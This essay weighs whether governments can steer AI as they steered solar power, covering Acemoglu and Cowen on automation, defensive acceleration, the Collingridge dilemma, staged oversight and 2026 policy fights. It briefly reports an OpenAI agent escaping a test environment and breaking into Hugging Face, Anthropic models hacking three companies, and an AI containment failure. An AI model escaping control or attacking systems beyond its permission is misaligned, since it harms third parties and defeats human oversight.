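Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal and gas. Governments paid for research and created demand for solar panels. In Germany, for example, the law guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity, which other electricity users paid for.

The cost of solar electricity fell by 89 per cent between 2010 and 2025, to $44 per megawatt-hour, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026). Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar generation rose from 256 terawatt-hours in 2015 to 2,778 in 2025. In the first half of 2026, solar supplied just over 10 per cent of the world's electricity, up from 5.6 per cent three years earlier, according to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar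 closer, Ember says* (2026).

In 2018, MIT News reported an estimate by Jessika Trancik of MIT that policies to enlarge the market accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar modules. With more customers, manufacturers could build bigger factories, which make each panel more cheaply. Her estimate predates a further fall of about two-thirds in module prices between 2022 and 2024, which Dardour and colleagues attribute mainly to the expansion of factories in China.

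A Swedish study, *Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies* (2026), found that solar innovation increased with energy prices, research funding and direct public investment, but not with support to consumers. This seems to contradict Trancik, but a factory can cut its costs by growing, without any new invention. Subsidies for customers may have made panels cheap in this way without leading to much more invention.

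No government chose this path as a whole. German electricity users paid for some of the early demand and Chinese manufacturers later built most of the factories, but no treaty divided the work between them. Countries that had never agreed to act on climate change also benefited, because their power companies wanted cheap electricity. This is a great advantage of redirecting technology over restraining it, since a country doesn't fall behind its rivals by buying a cheaper power source.

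Solar power has so far done more to stop the growth of fossil fuels than to replace them. It met 75 per cent of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, but generation from fossil fuels fell by only 0.2 per cent. Part of the reason is that solar panels can easily replace a gas plant at noon but not at night. Acemoglu and colleagues expected renewable energy to be a close substitute if people could store and transport it. Storage has since become much cheaper. Large batteries cost about 95 per cent less in 2025 than in 2010, and at the best sites, solar panels with batteries can now supply electricity around the clock for less than $85 per megawatt-hour. How easily customers can switch therefore depends partly on other inventions.

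### Cowen and Acemoglu on automation

In AI, Acemoglu is concerned with the choice between systems that take over workers' tasks and systems that give workers new ones. He and Cowen argued about it in July 2026 on Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, in the episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*. Cowen objected to the claim in Acemoglu's new book that automation "severs the link between mass production and shared prosperity". Cowen thinks automation created that link.

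Acemoglu replied that automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers labour's share of income in the companies and industries that automate, though wages may rise or fall. He isn't against automation, which spares people a lot of back-breaking work. But he thinks American wages grew quickly from the 1940s to the 1970s mainly because other technologies gave displaced workers new tasks. Citing research by David Autor and others, he said about 40 to 50 per cent of the work Americans do today is connected with such new tasks.

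Acemoglu's evidence for what happens without enough new tasks came from industrial robots. In the 1990s and 2000s, robots took over jobs such as welding and painting in American factories. He and the economist Pascual Restrepo found that wages fell for the kinds of workers who had done those jobs.

Cowen pointed out that American wages are very high. He said that labour's share of national income, counting pay in company shares, has fallen only from 62 to 60 per cent, which is "hardly a tragedy". He also asked for cases since the Second World War in which automation had, on the whole, lowered real wages in a rich country. Acemoglu didn't name one, and said that national figures mix automation with every other kind of technical change.

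Cowen is right that a fall in labour's share of income from 62 to 60 per cent does little harm to the average worker. Economic growth of 3.3 per cent, which usually takes about two years, brings total pay back to where it started. But the small fall doesn't settle the argument, because Acemoglu would also expect a fairly stable share when new tasks nearly made up for automation. If automation took away 12 percentage points and new tasks restored 10, the share would fall from 62 to 60. Nobody can tell from that net change what would happen if AI companies supplied only the automation.

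Cowen made a more awkward point, that new tasks often come from machines too, and Acemoglu agreed. The spreadsheet, for example, took over much of the arithmetic clerks used to do, but it also created work for people who build financial forecasts. An official in 1980 would have struggled to classify it as either automation or a source of new tasks.

Acemoglu's best argument that people have a choice was about carmakers. He said that Japanese, South Korean and, to some extent, German companies redesigned jobs to create many new tasks when they brought in robots, and that American companies did not. He mentioned this only briefly and gave no figures. If he is right, the same kind of robot can lead to different kinds of work. The Asian companies also took customers from the American ones over those decades, so creating tasks for people alongside robots can't have been a severe disadvantage.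 But managers made these choices, and the example doesn't show whether a government could have made American managers choose differently.

When Cowen asked what regulation would produce "pro-worker AI", Acemoglu said he did not want a regulator to decide which AI qualifies. He uses the term for AI that gives workers information and expertise so that they can do more, such as a system that lets nurses take on harder cases. He would start by changing what technology companies aspire to, with public policy in a supporting role.

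This is surprisingly mild from someone who helped develop the 2012 model, in which scientists work on whatever is most profitable and their aspirations make no difference. But changed attitudes can work if customers share them. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a study that found carmakers did more clean research when their customers cared more about the environment, especially where competition was strong. Between about 2000 and 2010, the growth in environmental concern and competition together had the same effect as a 40 per cent rise in the price of fuel. A hospital that preferred software designed for nurses could influence AI companies in the same way, but one that only wanted to cut its wage bill would push them in the other direction.

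### Whether AI that assists can compete

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think such efforts are bound to fail in the end. They compare giving a cleaner better tools, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish, with building a robot that does the whole job. However good the tools, each room still needs a person, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same is true of virtually every job.

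In terms of the 2012 model, they claim that tools that assist workers can lower costs only so far. Suppose tools cut the time a cleaner needs for a room from 30 minutes to five. At $20 an hour, the cleaner's time still costs $1.67 per room, and a robot that costs less than that will outcompete the cleaner. A temporary subsidy works for solar panels because they can keep improving until they are cheaper than coal. If assistive tools can never outcompete full automation, a government would have to subsidize them permanently.

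The example suits their argument unusually well, because most people who want a clean room don't care who cleaned it. Many parents would care whether a person taught their child, and a patient may want to hear bad news from a human doctor. These preferences could protect some jobs for a long time, but probably not most jobs in accounting or logistics.

Drago answers that assistance might improve faster than automation. He notes that solar panels got cheaper as companies made more of them, and expects the same of AI that assists people. It has more potential customers, since there are more workers than employers, and individuals take up new products faster than large companies. He also expects what he calls a "countermarket", in which the harm from one technology creates demand for another. For example, he thinks Ozempic sells better because of McDonald's. Similarly, he expects people who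 fear for their jobs to pay for tools that help them keep up. He wants developers to build these tools soon, while ordinary people still have wages to spend. His own company, Workshop Labs, is working on personal AI models that learn what one user knows and act only for that user. He admits he can't guarantee any of this will work.

Drago is right about who would want such tools, but workers often don't make the decision. A bookkeeper may gladly pay for an excellent assistant, but her employer will compare her salary with the price of a system that would replace her. Drago's argument also relied partly on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since.

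The comparison with solar power has another weakness. A discovery about solar cells does nothing for coal plants, and in the 2012 model, progress in one field doesn't help the other. But many AI assistants and many systems that replace workers use the same general AI models, so a better model improves both. A government that funded basic AI research in the hope of helping nurses might help replace them. It would have more influence over the products companies build on the models. Drago's suggestion of powerful but narrow systems, like the protein-structure program AlphaFold, would avoid some of this problem. Acemoglu also prefers models for specific fields, and said China develops more of them than the United States.

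### Defensive acceleration

People who worry more about catastrophe than wages may favor differential development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. For instance, a government might pay for better vaccines and air filters before more people learn to engineer viruses.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this into a programme in November 2023. He called it "d/acc", a reply to e/acc in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The physicist Michael Nielsen quotes much of it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin thinks technology has done enormous good and is uneasy about slowing it down, but he argues that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that profit-seeking companies won't find the right direction on their own.

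Buterin wants technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. This would save lives directly, but he also thinks it would help free societies, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful ruler. His example is Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade. He distrusts plans to make AI safe by putting a small group in charge of it. In nine polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred to delay advanced AI by ten years rather than let any one body control it. Nielsen notes that this is unsurprising, because Buterin's followers tend to want an alternative to state-run money.

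Buterin also thinks his message has a practical advantage over calls for a pause, because it gives developers something to build. For AI, he favours tools that extend human thinking, perhaps eventually through links to the brain, over systems that act independently.

Nielsen calls this a terrific vision, but he thinks Buterin leaves out how to pay for it. Safety is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid, so companies supply too little of it. The makers of the covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created. Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, because others would have had more reason to prepare for the next pandemic. Directed technical change offers part of an answer. A government could promise to buy a vaccine for any new virus at a generous price, which would give companies a reason to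 look for one before an outbreak.

Money wouldn't remove Nielsen's deeper worry about what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which a few people could do catastrophic damage. Nielsen (2024) adds in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that there may be no defence against some of them. He thinks the only protection in those cases is not to discover the recipe, which again requires restraint. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist. If they do, defensive acceleration would help with most dangers but not the worst ones.

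### What officials would need to know

A government that wants to redirect research has to choose which technology to favour, and it may choose badly. *Which Green Technology to Subsidize?* (2026) found that in South Korea a subsidy for hybrid cars would currently cut emissions more than one for battery-electric cars. This can happen if hybrids attract more of the people who would otherwise buy petrol cars, or if battery cars are not much cleaner after counting the emissions from generating their electricity. A subsidy for battery cars could still be better if it leads to much better batteries, but officials can't know in advance whether it will.

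A carbon tax avoids most of this problem. It is one of the general rules that Hayek favoured, because it raises the price of pollution and leaves inventors to find the best way to pollute less. It works because officials can measure carbon dioxide, and a tonne of it does the same damage whoever emits it. They have no comparable unit for automation by AI, and the same program may replace one accountant and help another to win more clients. Governments could tax wages less and machinery more, which would make replacing people slightly less profitable but would also discourage machines that make workers more productive.

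Separating protective technologies from dangerous ones is just as hard. Nielsen points out that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and that a country could kill people by withholding a vaccine, although nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He expected no general solution, only a long series of small, correct decisions. He was probably too pessimistic about some technologies, such as air filters, which are hard to imagine using in an attack. But software that finds security flaws is as useful for exploiting them as for repairing them, so subsidizing it may help both attackers and defenders.

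### Whether redirection only changes the order

Barnett and colleagues could accept the history of solar power and still say that governments changed only when it became cheap. They may be right. People had known for decades how to make solar cells, and somebody would probably have found a way to make them cheaply later in the century. Drago treats renewable energy as one of the great successes of differential development, though he exaggerates when he says it provides close to half of the world's electricity, since Ember puts its share at 33.8 per cent in 2025. But success in changing the order of inventions doesn't show that anyone can prevent an invention.

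The order in which technologies arrive can still have permanent effects. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so cheap solar power in 2025 does more for the climate than the same panels would in 2060. In Nielsen's military example, a country that builds a working missile shield before its rivals have long-range missiles is in a very different position from one that builds it afterwards.

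Timing also makes redirection difficult for AI. Solar power needed decades of support, and even the quick responses in the patent studies took several years. If companies could automate most office work within five years, a subsidy for AI that assists workers might only begin to take effect as the jobs disappeared. If full automation were twenty years away, the same subsidy could let a bookkeeper who is now 45 keep working until she retired.

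## Deciding without knowing where a technology leads

Officials who subsidize the wrong kind of electric car at least know that they want less carbon dioxide. With a radically new technology, people may not know which effects they want more or less of until millions are using it. Cowen and Acemoglu agree that nobody can see far ahead, but Cowen thinks people should proceed anyway, while Acemoglu thinks this uncertainty is a reason to be careful.

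### Radical agnosticism

Cowen doubts every specific forecast about AI, and he cites history as evidence. In his 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, he imagines someone objecting to fire because everything will burn and people will use it to kill each other. The objector would have been right about the danger, since fire has killed a great many people and destroyed whole cities. But nobody at the time could have weighed those deaths against pottery, iron and the steam engine. Cowen thinks people were right, on balance, to go ahead with both fire and printing.

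Cowen writes that people can predict the short term, "albeit imperfectly", and denies only that they are good at predicting the medium and long term. A printer in the 1450s could have predicted that scribes would lose work, but not that a German monk would use the press to help split the Church. So Cowen can consistently believe both that nobody knows how AI will have changed politics by 2060 and that engineers can find out whether next month's model helps people write computer viruses.

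The technologies in Cowen's examples gave people time to adjust, which AI may not. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his reply to the post that most Europeans living between Gutenberg's invention, around 1440, and the Reformation would hardly have noticed the printing press. The good record of past inventions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record an invention that had destroyed humanity. Survivors would find no such invention in their history, however dangerous inventions were.

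Cowen's other premise is that the old calm is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to preserve it. Mowshowitz mostly accepts this, and wrote at the time that he had no hope of preventing GPT-5. But if he were told he had to board an unsafe plane eventually, he would spend the time until then on aircraft safety. People who cannot preserve the old calm may still be able to choose between boarding this plane today and boarding a safer one in three years.

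### Whether ignorance makes disaster unlikely

Scott Alexander called Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because nobody has any idea how things will go, they will be fine. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Few people would be reassured by not knowing what it would do. Alexander then looked for a better version of Cowen's argument, but rejected all three he came up with.

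One version relies on base rates. None of the perhaps hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, so the next one probably will not either. Alexander replies that one could instead count the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species arose and, each time, wiped out its predecessor. The biology is doubtful, because some of those species may have gradually evolved into their successors. But he only needs the example to show that the answer depends on which cases one counts, and Cowen gave no argument for his choice.

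Another version is that AI could turn out in a hundred ways and extinction is only one of them, so it is about 1 per cent likely. By this reasoning, the starship becomes safer whenever somebody thinks of another harmless reason for its visit, such as buying uranium or spreading a religion. The last version treats anything unproven as impossible. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, although nobody had yet done a study.

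Cowen called extinction a "distant possibility", so it is reasonable for Alexander to ask whether that means 1 per cent, 10 per cent or 33 per cent, even if Cowen could answer that he was refusing to give a probability at all.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance does not work either. He writes that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. A person who knew nothing about the colour of a ball would then give 50 per cent each to red, blue and green, which adds up to an impossible 150 per cent. Knowing nothing is not a reason to choose any particular number. This supports his main point, that a low estimate of the risk needs an argument, but a high one does too. In this post, the only support he gives for his own estimate of 33 per cent is that he has thought about the question a lot.

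Mowshowitz makes a different objection, that people can sometimes judge a class of outcomes without predicting any one of them. Suppose twenty equally good horses run a race. Each has a 5 per cent chance of winning, so a forecast that names one horse is probably wrong. But if seven are grey, there is a 35 per cent chance that a grey horse wins. Extinction is also a class of outcomes, because it could happen in many ways. Mowshowitz thinks someone early in the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that the countries that mastered industry would dominate the others, without foreseeing how.

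He argues that AI systems that are faster and more intelligent than people, and that can copy themselves and pursue goals, will end up controlling the future, whatever the details. He expects this to go badly because most possible minds would not value what humans value.

This is the weakest part of his argument, because it counts possibilities much as the 1 per cent argument did. Most possible arrangements of steel and rubber would not drive anywhere, but most cars do, because engineers do not pick arrangements at random. AI companies do not pick minds at random either, since they train their models largely on human writing and test the results. How many of the horses are grey therefore depends on how well the companies can control what they build. Neither Mowshowitz's general argument nor Cowen's agnosticism can settle that, but experiments on current models can help.

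In September 2026 Cowen was challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that such people had mostly given him optimistic advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that some of it had paid off well. This is evidence that they foresaw the growth of AI, but not that they are right about its dangers. No investment could test their worst fear, human extinction, because no investor would survive it.

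### Easy to change or easy to understand

The British scholar David Collingridge described a general form of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know which changes they will want. By the time they know, their factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

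Dean Ball's history of electricity in Hyperdimensional illustrates the first half of the dilemma. Many Americans used to paint their walls dark red or green, partly to hide the soot from kerosene lamps. Electric light left no soot, so people could have white walls. Electricity also changed factories. Managers had to put the machines that needed the most power near the steam engine, but they could put electric machines anywhere, which helped make the assembly line possible. Manufacturing work then required less skill, which changed the labour market for decades. Ball asks who could have foreseen these effects.

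Probably nobody could have foreseen that electricity would lead to the assembly line, but people could see that bad wiring starts fires. In 1897, long before most American homes had electricity, insurers, engineers and other groups in the US agreed on a national electrical code. The code made electricity safer without determining what colour people painted their walls or how Henry Ford arranged his factory.

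British motoring law shows both halves of the dilemma. Marc Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with the "red flag" laws, which required a man to walk in front of a vehicle with a flag. John Q (2026) replies in *The red flag (not that one)* that Parliament wrote these laws for steam traction engines, which might frighten horses, and dropped the flag in 1878, before Karl Benz built his first car. When Parliament repealed the rest in 1896, England had at most a few dozen cars, so almost any rule would have been easy to impose. Parliament chose a speed limit of 14 miles an hour and soon raised it to 20. Drivers increasingly ignored the limit, and Parliament abolished it in 1931.

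In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people in Britain, when barely a tenth of households had one. About 70 per cent of the dead were walking or cycling. The next year the government introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in towns, and this time the police enforced it. Deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year. Britain now has fewer than 2,000 road deaths a year, with far more traffic.

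Late control was easier here than Collingridge's dilemma might suggest, because a speed limit changes how people drive without changing the car or the town. Rebuilding the suburbs around trams would have been much harder. The dilemma is therefore more serious for people who want to choose a technological path than for people who want to oversee one. But Britain took almost forty years to learn its lesson, and thousands of people died meanwhile. Cochrane and Cowen would accept some learning of this kind, which is possible only if a country survives its mistakes.

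Collingridge wanted people to keep the ability to change course rather than rely on better forecasting. They could do this by preferring technologies that are easy to correct and where mistakes do little damage. He drew on Karl Popper, who recommended small reforms whose results people could check and, if necessary, reverse. Cowen appeals to the same tradition with his remark about the "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)". But Popper advised people who cannot see far ahead to take small steps, which is close to the opposite of taking a plunge.

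### When waiting is worth its cost

Suppose a new technology has an 80 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 20 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 500. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20 on average, so refusing would be better. But society could also wait, at a loss of 10, or try the technology at a tenth of its full scale.

| | If the technology is good | If it is bad | Average |
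|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 100 | −500 | −20 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 90 | −10 | 70 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then go ahead | 90 | −510 | −30 |
| Try it at a tenth of the scale, then decide | 90 | −60 | 60 |

Waiting is worth 70 if it reveals whether the technology is good or bad, because society then gets most of the benefit and avoids the disaster. If people can learn only by using the technology, waiting makes whatever they do next worth 10 less. A small trial can solve this problem. If the technology is bad, the trial causes a tenth of the harm, and society stops there. But this works only if a small trial causes a small harm. A single escaped mirror bacterium might be as bad as a thousand, and then the trial would be worth −30, the same as waiting without learning anything.

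Waiting can be the best choice even if it doesn't reveal everything. Suppose a year of testing catches a bad technology only half the time and never rejects a good one. Waiting is then worth 20, which is still better than going ahead or refusing. With these payoffs, waiting breaks even with refusal if the tests catch three in ten bad technologies.

The example also gives a partial answer to radical agnosticism. If waiting reveals the truth, it is the best choice whenever the chance of disaster is between 2 and 90 per cent. Below 2 per cent society should go ahead at once, and above 90 per cent it should reject the technology without waiting. People who disagree widely about the risk can therefore agree to wait. Even someone who refuses to give any probability can see that waiting would fall short of the best choice by at most 10, while going ahead could fall short by 500. Cowen could still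 object that the payoffs are guesses, and that nobody knows whether a year's wait would teach anything.

Cowen's premise that there is no stasis to preserve changes the value of refusing. Suppose the world gets worse without the technology, perhaps because of war or pandemics, so that refusing is worth −40 instead of 0. Going ahead at −20 is then better than refusing, as Cowen says, but waiting and then deciding is still worth 62. So the premise is a good argument against giving up AI permanently, but it gives little reason to reject a delay that teaches people something. To reject the delay, Cowen needs his other premise, that a rival would use the time to build the same thing. If China would go ahead and cause the same disaster, an American delay would not prevent it.

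Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a more realistic version of this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, many industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Society learns over time whether the technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman found that society should adopt it slowly at first and then faster and faster, because the longer no disaster occurs, the more likely it is that the technology is safe.

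This evidence can build up quickly. Suppose a technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous and, if it is, the danger has a 30 per cent chance of becoming apparent in any given year. After five years with no sign of danger, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 4 per cent. In the earlier example, going ahead would then be worth about 76 instead of −20.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. This happens when the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, as it might if the same ability lets a system run a power grid well or wreck it. Rapid progress then increases what society could lose as well as what it could gain. They also found that companies adopt the technology too quickly if they do not pay for all the damage it might do. Taxing every industry at the same rate would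 help but usually would not be enough, because a mistake in a power station does more harm than one in an advertising agency.

The model supports gradual adoption rather than a fixed pause. It does not resolve the hardest question, which is how fast to start, since a society that learns only by using AI would learn very little if it started very slowly.

### Oversight that needs no long forecast

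Most forms of oversight rely on the short-term knowledge that Cowen thinks people can have. They differ in what officials have to know beforehand and in which harms they miss.

In a staged release, a company gives a product to a hundred people, then to ten thousand, then to everyone, and stops if something goes wrong, so nobody has to predict the problem in advance. This works well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because a hundred users will suffer less harm than a hundred million, but not when a single malicious user can cause serious harm or the company has already published the model for anyone to copy.

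Tests before release can catch some of those dangers, but the testers have to decide what to look for. An inspector in 1900 could have measured how quickly a car stopped, but would not have thought to measure what its exhaust did to the climate. Incident reporting partly makes up for this by recording surprises after they happen, including near misses that hurt nobody, but somebody still has to decide in advance which incidents are serious enough to report. According to California Political Review's *AI Kill-Switch Folly* (2026), a hostile commentary on the state governor's plans, officials said that an AI containment failure in July 2026 fell below the reporting threshold in California's law. A low threshold would catch more surprises, but it would also overwhelm officials with trivial reports.

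Liability rules require even less of officials, because a company that expects to pay for harm has its own reason to look for it. Ball complains that laws on AI often forbid harm without settling who is responsible for it. Clear liability rules would settle that. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $200 billion can earn $50 billion from a product that has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, twice the profit, but the company can lose only $200 billion. Its own expected loss is therefore $20 billion, so it will release the product. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem if any insurer would sell the policy, but liability is no use against extinction.

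Officials can also impose limits that they can lift later. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. But a temporary rule is useful for learning only if officials lift it because they have learned something, and outsiders cannot easily check the reasons for a private deal. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

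Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build these abilities before they need them. They reject both leaving AI to the market and strict precaution, partly because the precautionary principle offers little guidance on what to regulate when nobody knows the risks. Their proposals include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They also want companies to guard their models against theft, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. They think governments should start now, since it takes years to hire and train people who understand the technology.

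Winter and Bullock say their measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies. That is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for compulsory testing, which could delay every new model. They may also underrate the political danger that an agency with flexible powers and expert staff can respond as quickly to a false alarm as to a real threat.

AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues for resilience, which means strengthening the things that people might use AI to attack. A hospital that repairs its software and backs up its records is safer whichever model an attacker uses, so nobody has to predict the model. The essay warns that governments that neglect this work may later be forced into harsher and less effective measures, such as trying to stop the spread of AI models. Resilience is a good defense against computer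 crime, but it would help less against an AI system that its makers could no longer control, because such a system could look for whatever the defenders had missed.

### The case against early rules

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, goes further than Cowen. chandsooran's *Cochrane's Law* quotes a passage in which he argues that no commentator has ever correctly predicted what a new technology would do to society, from movable type to Twitter, and that historians still disagree about what these inventions did, even with centuries of hindsight. Rules based on such predictions would therefore address imaginary problems and could block real benefits.

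The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reproduces part of the essay's conclusion, where Cochrane cites Acemoglu as an example of thinking he opposes. Acemoglu wrote that societies are so complex that disrupting them can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences, and that people urgently need to pay more attention to how the next wave of innovation could affect their institutions. Cochrane agrees that societies are complex, but he thinks this complexity would make regulators fail.

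Cowen's argument is strongest against rules meant to produce a particular kind of society, and weaker against rules about physical dangers. For example, chemists didn't need a theory of how refrigerators change society to warn that CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

The same disagreement returned in July 2026, when more than 200 economists signed *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, told Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026) that "we are driving in the fog". Cochrane responded, "You must be kidding", Axios reported. He objected that the statement told policymakers to steer AI before they had any idea what they were doing.

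Both men have a point, because not knowing where a technology leads is a good reason to gather information and perhaps go more slowly, but not to choose a new direction. According to Basharzad (2026), in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, Cowen also signed the statement, so his agnosticism evidently does not stop him from wanting some preparation.

Cowen still thinks AI could stay lightly regulated for now, as he argued in a 22 October post reported in EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026). He thinks much of the American economy becomes overregulated once rules arrive, so even if AI has too few rules today, overregulation will have "decades, maybe centuries, to catch up and even the ledger". He gave no data and did not say how much regulation would be too much.

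The post fits poorly with two things Cowen wrote earlier. In 2023 he thought nobody could predict the medium-term effects of AI, but in the post he predicted how governments would treat it for decades. He could reply that the habits of governments are easier to predict than a new technology. He had also written that Americans designed or tolerated their society so that it could take the plunge. If much of their economy is overregulated, that claim is at best half true. Alexander had already joked that Americans designed their society for "excellence at strangling innovation", and that AI was the one problem for which this might be useful.

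British motoring law is a counterexample to the idea that rules only accumulate. Parliament relaxed the rules in 1878 and 1896 and abolished the speed limit in 1931. The limit that towns got four years later was higher than the old one, though the police now enforced it. This one case cannot refute a claim about the whole American economy, and Cowen may well be right about housing or medicine. But waiting could also make the eventual rules worse. Faster, Please!'s *Regulate AI now—or else?* describes the view of Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, that regulation is inevitable and supporters of AI should help write moderate rules before a panic. Cowen argued similarly in March for giving officials a limited way to interfere so that they would not seize the whole industry.

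Too few rules now and too many later also do not cancel out. If a badly tested AI system kills a patient in 2027, needless paperwork in 2060 adds a second loss without making up for the first. The two errors would balance only in an average of the amount of regulation over time, which does not itself harm or help anyone.

Ball told Wiblin that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the people are supposed to have an impulse and the government to respond. Reacting is a sensible way to deal with speeding, since voters shocked by 7,000 deaths can demand a speed limit. It fails if the first accident is so large that nobody can respond, or if a dangerous model has already spread to millions of computers.

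Excessive rules can also do permanent harm. Repealing a rule that delayed a drug doesn't help patients who have already died without it. But the repeal still helps people who fall ill later, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction.

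## Attempts to steer AI collectively

Several events in 2026 called for a response from the reactive government Ball describes. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Nine days after OpenAI took responsibility, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies. By December AI employees, company heads, members of Congress and voters in dozens of towns had tried to slow the technology or influence where it goes.

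### The case for steering

The democratic case for steering AI has four premises. People affected by a technology have a claim to a say in it. The companies that profit from AI do not bear all the risks they create. No developer can slow down alone without falling behind the others. Frontier AI can be built by so few companies, using chips from so few suppliers, that governments can regulate them all. If these premises are true, a limit on all developers is justified and practical.

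The claim that people should have a say in decisions that affect them is hard to state precisely. A new bakery affects the old one across the road, but few people would give the old baker a veto. The claim is much stronger when somebody exposes others to serious danger without asking them. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", but an American law would give a say to only about 4 per cent of the world's population. People in Kenya and Brazil would also suffer from an AI disaster, and they do not vote for Congress.

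David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and used to lead his AI policy, disputes the premise about incentives. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he argues that AI companies face massive product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already avoid unpredictable models. He is right about ordinary damage, since OpenAI has good reason to stop its agents from hacking other companies. But the incentive weakens once the possible damage exceeds what a company owns. Europe is about to rely more on liability anyway. From 9 December 2026, under the European Union's strict product-liability rules, a victim won't need to prove that the maker was careless (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

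Sacks also rejects the claim that developers cannot slow down alone. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead", since they have a duopoly at the frontier and say their lead is growing. If so, each has little to fear from smaller companies but could still lose ground to the other. They could agree to slow down together, but an agreement between competitors to restrict what they produce may break antitrust law. Sacks told them to agree not to build superintelligence and also to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law, which would be hard to do without legal risk.

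Each company delayed some training by a few weeks in 2026, so the premise is false for short delays. It is more plausible for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, because a company that waited that long could lose its customers and best engineers.

The last premise, that governments need to reach only a few companies, is true today but may not stay true. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) says Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the leaders alone had to stop, others would reach the same point within months, so a limit would have to cover new developers as they caught up. Chips are also easier to control before they are sold than after. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China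 through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it.

### What to put to a vote

Even if the public should have a say in AI, a majority need not decide everything about it. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley distinguishes two ideas of democracy. In a pluralist democracy, people with very different beliefs share control of their government, but no group can force its idea of a good life on the others. People who favour a homogenising democracy believe that the majority holds the right values, even if only secretly, and want to organise all of society around those values.

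Masley imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone builds. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque but will probably lose the vote, even though the mosque would harm nobody. He thinks opponents of data centres often make the same mistake when they say nobody is asking for them. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day. If a quarter of the public likes a product and half hates it, he argues, the half should not be able to ban it merely because there are more of them.

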